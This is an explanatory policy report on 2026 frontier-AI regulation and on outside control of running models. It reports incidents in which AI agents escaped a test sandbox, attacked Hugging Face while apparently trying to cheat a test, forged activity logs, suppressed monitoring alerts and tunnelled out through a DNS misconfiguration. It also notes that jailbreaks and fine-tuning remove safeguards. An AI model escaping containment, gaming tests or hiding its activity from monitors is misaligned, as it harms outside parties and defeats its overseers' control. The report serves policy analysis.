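Outside the EU, China has the strictest control over releases. A company must pass a government security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. California, New York and South Korea make developers describe how they manage serious risks and report some accidents, but they don't require government approval before a launch. A state can still act afterwards, as California did on 16 November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents.

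### California makes developers keep their promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The strictest duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

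The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside testers, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any. However, if a developer writes that an outside body will test every model before release, it must have that testing done. In Britain, the same promise to AISI would have no legal force.

A developer can still change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. The law required developers to explain such a change but did not require them to get permission for it.

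When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may publish them on launch day, so the public may not learn of a danger until then. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

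Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. Private groups can only point out possible breaches. In September, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, had said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

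Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intentions", when managing catastrophic risk takes demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later laws, because acting too early may fix bad rules in place and waiting may leave the public exposed. The report describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 does much more to support company-designed practices than government checks, because it gives no testing body a right to examine a model.

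### New York and South Korea

Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers passed a much tougher version in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law.

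The final act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office to oversee these developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office cannot block a release, and developers do not have to hire an outside auditor.

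South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets other criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can send investigators and order a company to stop or correct a violation. These powers are more direct than any that SB 53 gives Californian officials, but the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

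The Korean act gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis for research on risks and evaluation methods. The institute can advise the ministry, but only the ministry can issue orders.

### What China checks before a launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials review the documents and test the model themselves before the service can open, so what Chinese law calls a filing works much like a licence.

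The assessment mainly examines the model's output. A national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, damage to the country's image, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. The assessor draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The assessor also checks a sample of the training data.

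The standard sets no limit on how well a model may hack. GPT-6.2 Astra would not fail this assessment just because it succeeded on AISI's hardest range, but a chatbot that discussed forbidden politics too freely would fail. China therefore has the power that Western safety institutes lack, but uses it mostly for a different purpose. Its example shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch. It is a less useful guide to how long a search for dangerous abilities would take, because marking answers to set questions is far easier than attacking a simulated network for 15 hours.

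The measures set no fines of their own and refer to other Chinese laws for most punishments. If those laws don't cover a violation, the regulator can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. It can also have China's network operators block foreign services that break the rules, which doesn't require the developer's help. But the measures don't apply to research or to services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an accident during a company's internal testing or copies of a Chinese open-weight model running abroad.

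### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 also happened during internal testing. The company was running experimental models without their usual safeguards on a cybersecurity test. AI agents based on these models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they exploited a software flaw and reached the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that drew on METR's investigation, reported that about 1,200 of the agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test.

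Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days later.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody reported any of these at Hugging Face.

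However, one definition might have fitted. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The definition excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but a hacking test isn't obviously designed to elicit forged logs. The state could have argued that the definition was broad enough to cover them, but it would still have had to show the higher risk.

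OpenAI had opposed California's safety legislation, but in August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation too. It proposed defining these incidents fairly narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information.

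Governor Newsom went further on 18 November, when he published recommendations for state safety standards and compulsory independent testing during training and after release. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack.

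The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them. California has already enacted two narrower laws on outside testers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly analysis describes the organisations under SB 813 as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum.

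### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta based the lawsuit on two older and much broader laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both and does not mention SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a polluted river, because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Under this theory, the state can act before a disaster kills people.

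The complaint says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

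Bonta wants an injunction (a court order to change how OpenAI works) and an order to remove the danger. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices and pay civil penalties. Each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would pay $2,500 per violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

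The state's allegations remain unproved. In early December the case was still at its first stage. Bonta had filed it less than three weeks before, and a defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after being served to respond.

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, because someone must first claim that a defendant broke the law or caused harm. But an injunction applies to future conduct. A judge could turn a tester's advice into a legal duty, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor every test continuously or to pay an outside expert to check that it does. Executives who disobeyed could be punished for contempt of court. Bonta could also obtain such terms in a settlement, which the court could then enforce.

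A lawsuit may take many years. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can grant a temporary injunction much sooner, but only if the state persuades the judge that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than granting the injunction.

### How a tester's report becomes evidence

The agent numbers in California's complaint match those in METR's report on the attack. A report like this can help prosecutors work out what happened, whom to question and which records to demand. At trial, the judge may not accept the report itself as proof, because the other side must be able to challenge its claims. The state may need testimony from an investigator or the original logs.

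A report written before an accident can be even more damaging. A tester's written warning that a developer's sandbox is weak can be evidence that the developer knew of the danger, even if the tester got some details wrong. If the developer in the hypothetical launch on 20 March ignored the tester's finding and a customer then used the model in a serious attack, the victims' lawyers would want to show the report to a jury. The developer's own lawyers might therefore advise delaying the launch.

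The same fear can make a developer less willing to allow testing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were able to study the July attack because OpenAI chose to give them access. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A negligence case would depend on the answers to those questions.

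Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. In October the company disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and in November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that both appear in the complaint. A company that expects its publications to be used against it may publish less, unless the law requires disclosure or protects companies that disclose promptly.

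Bonta first tried to get the facts by subpoena. At the end of September he served one on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI replied to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a company resists a subpoena, the attorney general generally has to ask a judge to enforce it, while the European Commission can itself fine a company that refuses a request.

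### What the penalties cost

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, would earn enough within an hour to pay most of these maximum penalties.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
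| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 13 seconds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation and defendant | 2 seconds |

The EU's maximum fine equals 11 days of the same company's revenue. Even for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The maximum penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI's two entities would together owe at most $400,000. The complaint also alleges roughly 17,600 hostile actions by the agents in the July attack. If each of those were a violation, the maximum would be $88 million, or about 15 hours of revenue at $50 billion a year. A court could also count one violation for each person a misleading statement reached, which might produce a far larger sum.

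An injunction that slowed the training of new models could cost a developer more than any of these penalties. The claim for profits is harder to value, since a developer earns nothing directly from an internal test.

OpenAI also faces claims from people who say its products injured them. In February a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). At least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot before Bonta filed his case. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which could worry an executive more than a fine on the company would.

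Four days before Bonta's suit, campaign groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a wider pattern of incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law and must show that they themselves lost money or property. That may be difficult for a campaign group if no agent has attacked its own systems.

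### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override (pre-empt) state law, but it has not passed a general law doing so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules.

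An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states too heavily. In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, Mission Local reported, and in November California was planning to extend SB 53.

The case for national rules is that a model is the same in every state, and fifty sets of duties would cost developers money without making the model safer. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government should regulate AI. New York reduced the problem by following California's text closely. SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially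 equivalent to California's. But there is no federal law to replace the state laws, so overriding them now would leave most American developers with no binding safety duties specific to frontier models.

Pre-emption might not end the lawsuits. If Congress overrode only laws written for AI, California could still use its rules on deception and public nuisance, which apply to every business. A broader law could block those claims too, so OpenAI's legal exposure would depend on the wording of the federal law.

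### Can liability do the work of an inspector?

Some people think developers will behave well enough without an inspector if they must disclose their practices and pay for the harm they cause. A developer understands its own model better than any official does, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for dangers that regulations don't cover. Lawmakers then don't need to predict which test will matter in two years. Customers, investors and journalists can compare a company's published framework with its conduct, and employees with whistleblower protection can report what outsiders can't see. OpenAI's behaviour after July gives this view some support. It disclosed the attack, let in outside investigators and asked for a stricter law, all before California sued, though public pressure probably mattered too.

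Liability works best when the harm is visible, the victim can prove who caused it and the developer can afford to pay. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but a less careful victim might not have, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible, or that a rival's model would have given the same help. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

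Disclosure has a similar weakness, because the developer writes the document that the public relies on. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, argues that mandatory audits under SB 1047 could have started work on preventing incidents like July's. An auditor with a right of entry could have asked about the irregular behaviour in May, two months before the attack, without OpenAI's permission or a lawsuit, though an audit might still have missed the flaw in the sandbox.

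## Can anyone outside the company limit a running model?

Outsiders usually cannot limit a running model without the company's help. A court or the European Commission can issue an order, but the company's engineers would have to carry it out. If China blocks a foreign service, the model keeps running everywhere else.

The effect an order can have depends on who has the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. A developer can keep the weights on servers and sell access, use the model only inside the company, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

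### Models on the developer's servers

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the request goes to a data centre that OpenAI runs or rents. Software there checks the account and screens the request, the model writes an answer, and more software screens the answer. The user never receives the model's weights, so OpenAI can refuse a request, change the model or end the service at any time.

| Control | What it can do | Main weakness |
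|---|---|---|
| Access by account | Limit a model to vetted users or shut out an abuser | An abuser can open new accounts or borrow one |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Jailbreaks get past them, and they block some harmless work |
| Rate limits | Cap how much one account can use the model | An attacker can spread the work over several accounts |
| Withdrawal of a version | Remove one model and leave others running | Another model may have the same ability |
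| Shutdown | Stop the servers | Everybody loses the service, including people defending networks |

The developer operates all of these controls. A cloud company that sells access to a model through its own service, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models, operates some of them too. A cloud company that only rents out servers can shut them down but usually can't screen individual requests.

OpenAI gives some advanced cyber and life-science abilities only to specialists it has vetted, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also compares activity across accounts to find people preparing cyberattacks or biological weapons, or using the model's answers to copy it. An outside tester cannot see records of this activity unless the company shares them.

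Rate limits may help slow attackers. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 5 million tokens a day per account would force an attacker to take six days or use six accounts. But it would also delay programmers with large, harmless jobs, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

Officials can influence who gets access, but they depend on the company to grant or refuse it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to stagger GPT-5.6's launch customer by customer, which only OpenAI could do. Officials also relied on Anthropic to carry out the order against Fable 5 by switching the model off.

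The police could enter a data centre with a warrant and cut the power. That would also stop other customers' work on the same machines, and the developer could keep running the model in another data centre or another country.

The British government lacks even the legal power to order a developer to stop a running model. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this in *Guardrails for growth* as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. The committee of MPs also noted that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If Parliament created the power, ministers could threaten a foreign developer's British business but would still need the developer's engineers to stop the model.

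### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second switch

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026 and presented each pause as its own decision. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

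OpenAI began another pause on 20 September after an agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added new blocks in two independent layers.

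In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster switch, a central system connected to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The delay occurs because the servers that run the models check whether a job still has permission to run, but store the last answer for a short time. The system acts through these servers, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job included no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

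The 35 seconds start only once someone decides to stop the job. If OpenAI's staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September checking and deciding, the new switch would have saved little time. In August the company said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Either the September alert had a lower priority or the teams took about five times as long as they should have. OpenAI set the 30-minute rule itself, so it can decide whether to overlook a breach.

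OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring behind such decisions adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. A developer short of computing power would free up a lot of it by monitoring less, and outsiders might not notice.

An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders on risks under the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which is being rewritten. The leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. The leaders sometimes choose caution. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But another company can face similar risks and carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind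 of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's in August.

A switch like Control Room would make it technically easier to give an outside body some control. A regulator could hold a second key to it, with the power to stop a job but not to start one. The key would be of little use without access to the monitors' alerts, because the regulator wouldn't know which of many thousands of jobs to stop. Hackers might also try to steal the key, which would let them halt the company's research, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. OpenAI built Control Room for research, so a regulator would need a separate way to control ChatGPT.

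### Models that work inside the company

A test tied to public release will miss a model that the developer never plans to release. The model most active in the July attack was of this kind. 日本時事新聞 reported that it was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no launch date for it that an institute could have asked the company to postpone.

Even a model intended for the public may do a lot of work before its launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages. OpenAI first trains and uses a model in isolated research environments. Staff then use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. At this stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour. The third stage is release to the public. If an institute gets access ten days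 before the launch, the model may already have been working inside the company for weeks.

Research can also use far more computing power than an ordinary customer would. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. A tester who studies one agent for four days may learn little about what thousands can do together.

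Internal use has exposed failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI paused access after new kinds of failure appeared. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one case the model found many stuck programs and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it could run. OpenAI used these failures to design new and better tests, but its own systems were at risk in the meantime.

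In October 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that risks now emerge during development, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wanted to help industry agree on best practice, which might later inform formal standards. The EU's duty to notify the Commission and California's confidential risk summaries both apply during development, but neither law requires a developer to get permission before its staff use a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, covers models released to outsiders but only some risks from internal use.

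In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This check would come earlier, at the point where the danger may arise. But OpenAI is still developing its framework for such documents. Unless a law gives someone else the right to read and reject them, the company will judge them itself.

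Outside evaluators have begun to work inside OpenAI by invitation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They study the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on its premises. They can learn much more there than through an account, and might notice problems while a model is still in training. They can warn OpenAI but have no public authority to stop it.

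There are good reasons to hesitate before letting an outsider halt a model. The model changes throughout training, so an inspector would have to stay for months and would see valuable trade secrets. A mistaken halt could also leave very expensive machines idle. That risk is a reason to start with narrow conditions for a halt, such as evidence that a model has reached the internet without permission, which is much easier for inspectors to establish than whether a model is generally dangerous.

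### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has them can make a perfect copy, and the publisher may not know who has one. The publisher can delete the original download page, and a government can order websites to remove the files, but copies on private computers will still work.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists five safeguards that developers use: filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access and testing it before release. The developer can monitor use and control access only when people use the model on its servers, so someone who runs the model on their own machine avoids both safeguards.

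Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training. Developers use examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can fine-tune it on new examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the general point that no lab can enforce its guardrails once a model's weights are public.

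The lack of outside control is also why many people want open models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and researchers can examine the weights. A foreign company that depends on an open model can't lose it overnight because of a letter like Lutnick's.

### How much time does a restriction buy?

If a government keeps a closed model off the market, it limits access to a dangerous ability only until another model has it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Other measurements are similar. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the open model GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older.

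The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so the most time a restriction can gain is the lag minus the time between the release and the restriction.

| When a lasting restriction begins | Time left before an open model catches up |
|---|---|
| On release day | 4 to 7 months |
| One month later | 3 to 6 months |
| Three months later | 1 to 4 months |
| Seven months later | None |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports similar results for the two models on three new cyber ranges. A permanent ban on Mythos 5 from its first day would therefore have kept that level of ability out of open models for about five months. Fable 5, the public version, was off the market for 19 days, roughly an eighth of that time.

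A closed rival may catch up even sooner than an open one. By about the start of May, only weeks after Mythos Preview, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. This matters less if the closed rival has good safeguards. A government that wants to keep an ability from criminals should worry more about the open model, which criminals can modify, but restricting one closed model doesn't stop either kind of rival.

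These estimates come from a period when most leading closed models were on sale, and a ban might lengthen the lag. Some developers of open models may train them on closed models' answers. Axios reported that the security firm Graphistry had suggested Z.ai did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry is right, withholding a closed model would also deprive its imitators of training material.

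Defenders can use the four to seven months to look for flaws and repair the most important systems, though some organisations take years to replace old equipment. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A total ban would make that time less useful, because defenders couldn't use the model either. Limiting the model to vetted security teams, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, makes better use of that time.

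### Duties on cloud companies

Since developers control their own models, some proposals would give part of that control to the companies that supply their computing power. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends "Know Your Customer" checks like those banks make. A cloud company would find out who is renting enough computing power for a frontier model, who ultimately controls that customer, and whether later activity suggests serious misuse or an attempt to avoid the rules. Microsoft also wants governments to establish legal authority in advance for a series of measures that could end in cutting off a developer's computing power.

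Customer checks by cloud companies are the most mature technical option. These companies already know who their largest customers are and can close their accounts. The checks could also catch someone who rents many chips to run an open model, but not someone with suitable machines at home. No separate host can refuse service to a developer that owns its data centres, and a customer can rent from a company in a country that doesn't require the checks.

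Microsoft has an interest in the proposal because it is one of the largest cloud companies and could afford the checks more easily than a small competitor. The rules would also leave the power to limit a model with the host, so a government would still have to send it an order. But a host may be more willing to comply than the developer, because it has other customers and would lose less if one model were delayed.

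Checking a customer's identity reveals fairly little, but to recognise misuse, the host might have to read confidential work, including medical or legal files. The records would help a spy find the most valuable computers to attack. A government with the power to cut off computing could also use it to punish a company, and a federal court has found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Requiring the government to publish its grounds and giving companies quick access to a judge would reduce that danger, but would slow down an emergency order.

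Microsoft also proposes an "externally controlled safety brake" that could pause, isolate or end an AI system's unauthorised activity. If "externally" means only outside the model, the operator's own staff could control the brake, much as OpenAI's staff do with Control Room, and outsiders might have no way to use it.

### Watching for large training runs

A government could also require developers to report large training runs before they start. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. With advance reports, a testing body would know which models to expect and have time to arrange tests during training.

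Runs of this size are hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 30,000 chips just over three months. Somebody has to buy or rent those chips, house them and supply a lot of electricity. An inspector could compare a developer's report with its cloud bills and power use.

Reporting is simple, but verifying what the chips were doing is harder. A busy data centre may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer could split a training run between sites. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient, because later models reach the same ability with fewer operations. Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies and universities that pose little risk.

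A report that gives only the size and date of a training run reveals few secrets. But inspectors may need detailed logs to verify it, and those could show a competitor how the developer trains its models. Governments also have their own AI projects and might be tempted to pass on what they learn. Requiring developers to report a run would be less open to abuse than requiring them to get permission for it, but reporting alone would not stop anything.

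### Chips that report on their own use

Chip-based verification would let an inspector check some of a developer's claims against evidence from the hardware. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement about which software it is running, and an inspector can check that the signature is genuine. In more ambitious versions, the chip would keep a record of a training run, or stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence.

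A chip can also give evidence of its location. An inspector's server sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slower reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay.

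Some commercial chips can already sign statements about their software, and cloud customers use this to protect confidential data. Proving what tens of thousands of chips did over three months is much harder, and the methods for doing so are still mostly research proposals. The owner also keeps the chips in its own building and has plenty of time to tamper with them. Chips sold without the feature will stay in use for years, and a manufacturer outside the scheme would have no reason to add it.

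In principle, this method can protect privacy better than an inspector who reads the logs, because a chip could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the data or the weights. A chip that only reports gives less control than one that needs a licence, but it is much safer to try first. A chip that needs a licence can be switched off remotely, and anyone who stole the licensing key could disable hospitals' and banks' machines along with the developer's. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the government that controlled the licences.

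### Weights that resist tampering

The remaining approach is to make an open model safe enough that nobody needs to control it after release. Developers can try to train the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily restore a dangerous ability. They can also filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. A jailbreak then can't extract that material, though a determined user can try to teach it to the model.

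AISI tested this kind of filtering in open-weight protein models. In an assessment published on 26 October 2026, it found the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The filtering may therefore stop a casual user but fail against someone with the right data and the skill to retrain the model. It still has some value, because finding that data and retraining the model is harder than removing a model's refusals.

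Filtering training data may work less well for hacking than for biology. A model that can find flaws in order to repair them has learned most of what it needs to attack them, and removing that knowledge would make it a worse programmer. An agent with internet access can also look up some of what its developer left out.

Unlike the other methods, filtering training data doesn't require anyone to monitor users. But someone has to choose what information to exclude, and a government could extend the list from viruses to politics. China's chatbot tests already include political limits. Filtering also happens before or during training, so it depends on a developer that is willing to do it or a law that can be enforced against that developer.

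## How do regulators that approve products in advance get their power?

In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's permission before it can sell a new medicine, deliver a new type of airliner or start up a nuclear reactor. The agency withholds permission if the company's evidence is too weak. No Western government has such a rule for frontier models. Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants one modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process for approving medicines.

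### Medicines

The FDA got this power after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. It had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in advance, says Congress responded in 1938 by making firms submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. The FDA then had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required proof that a drug works.

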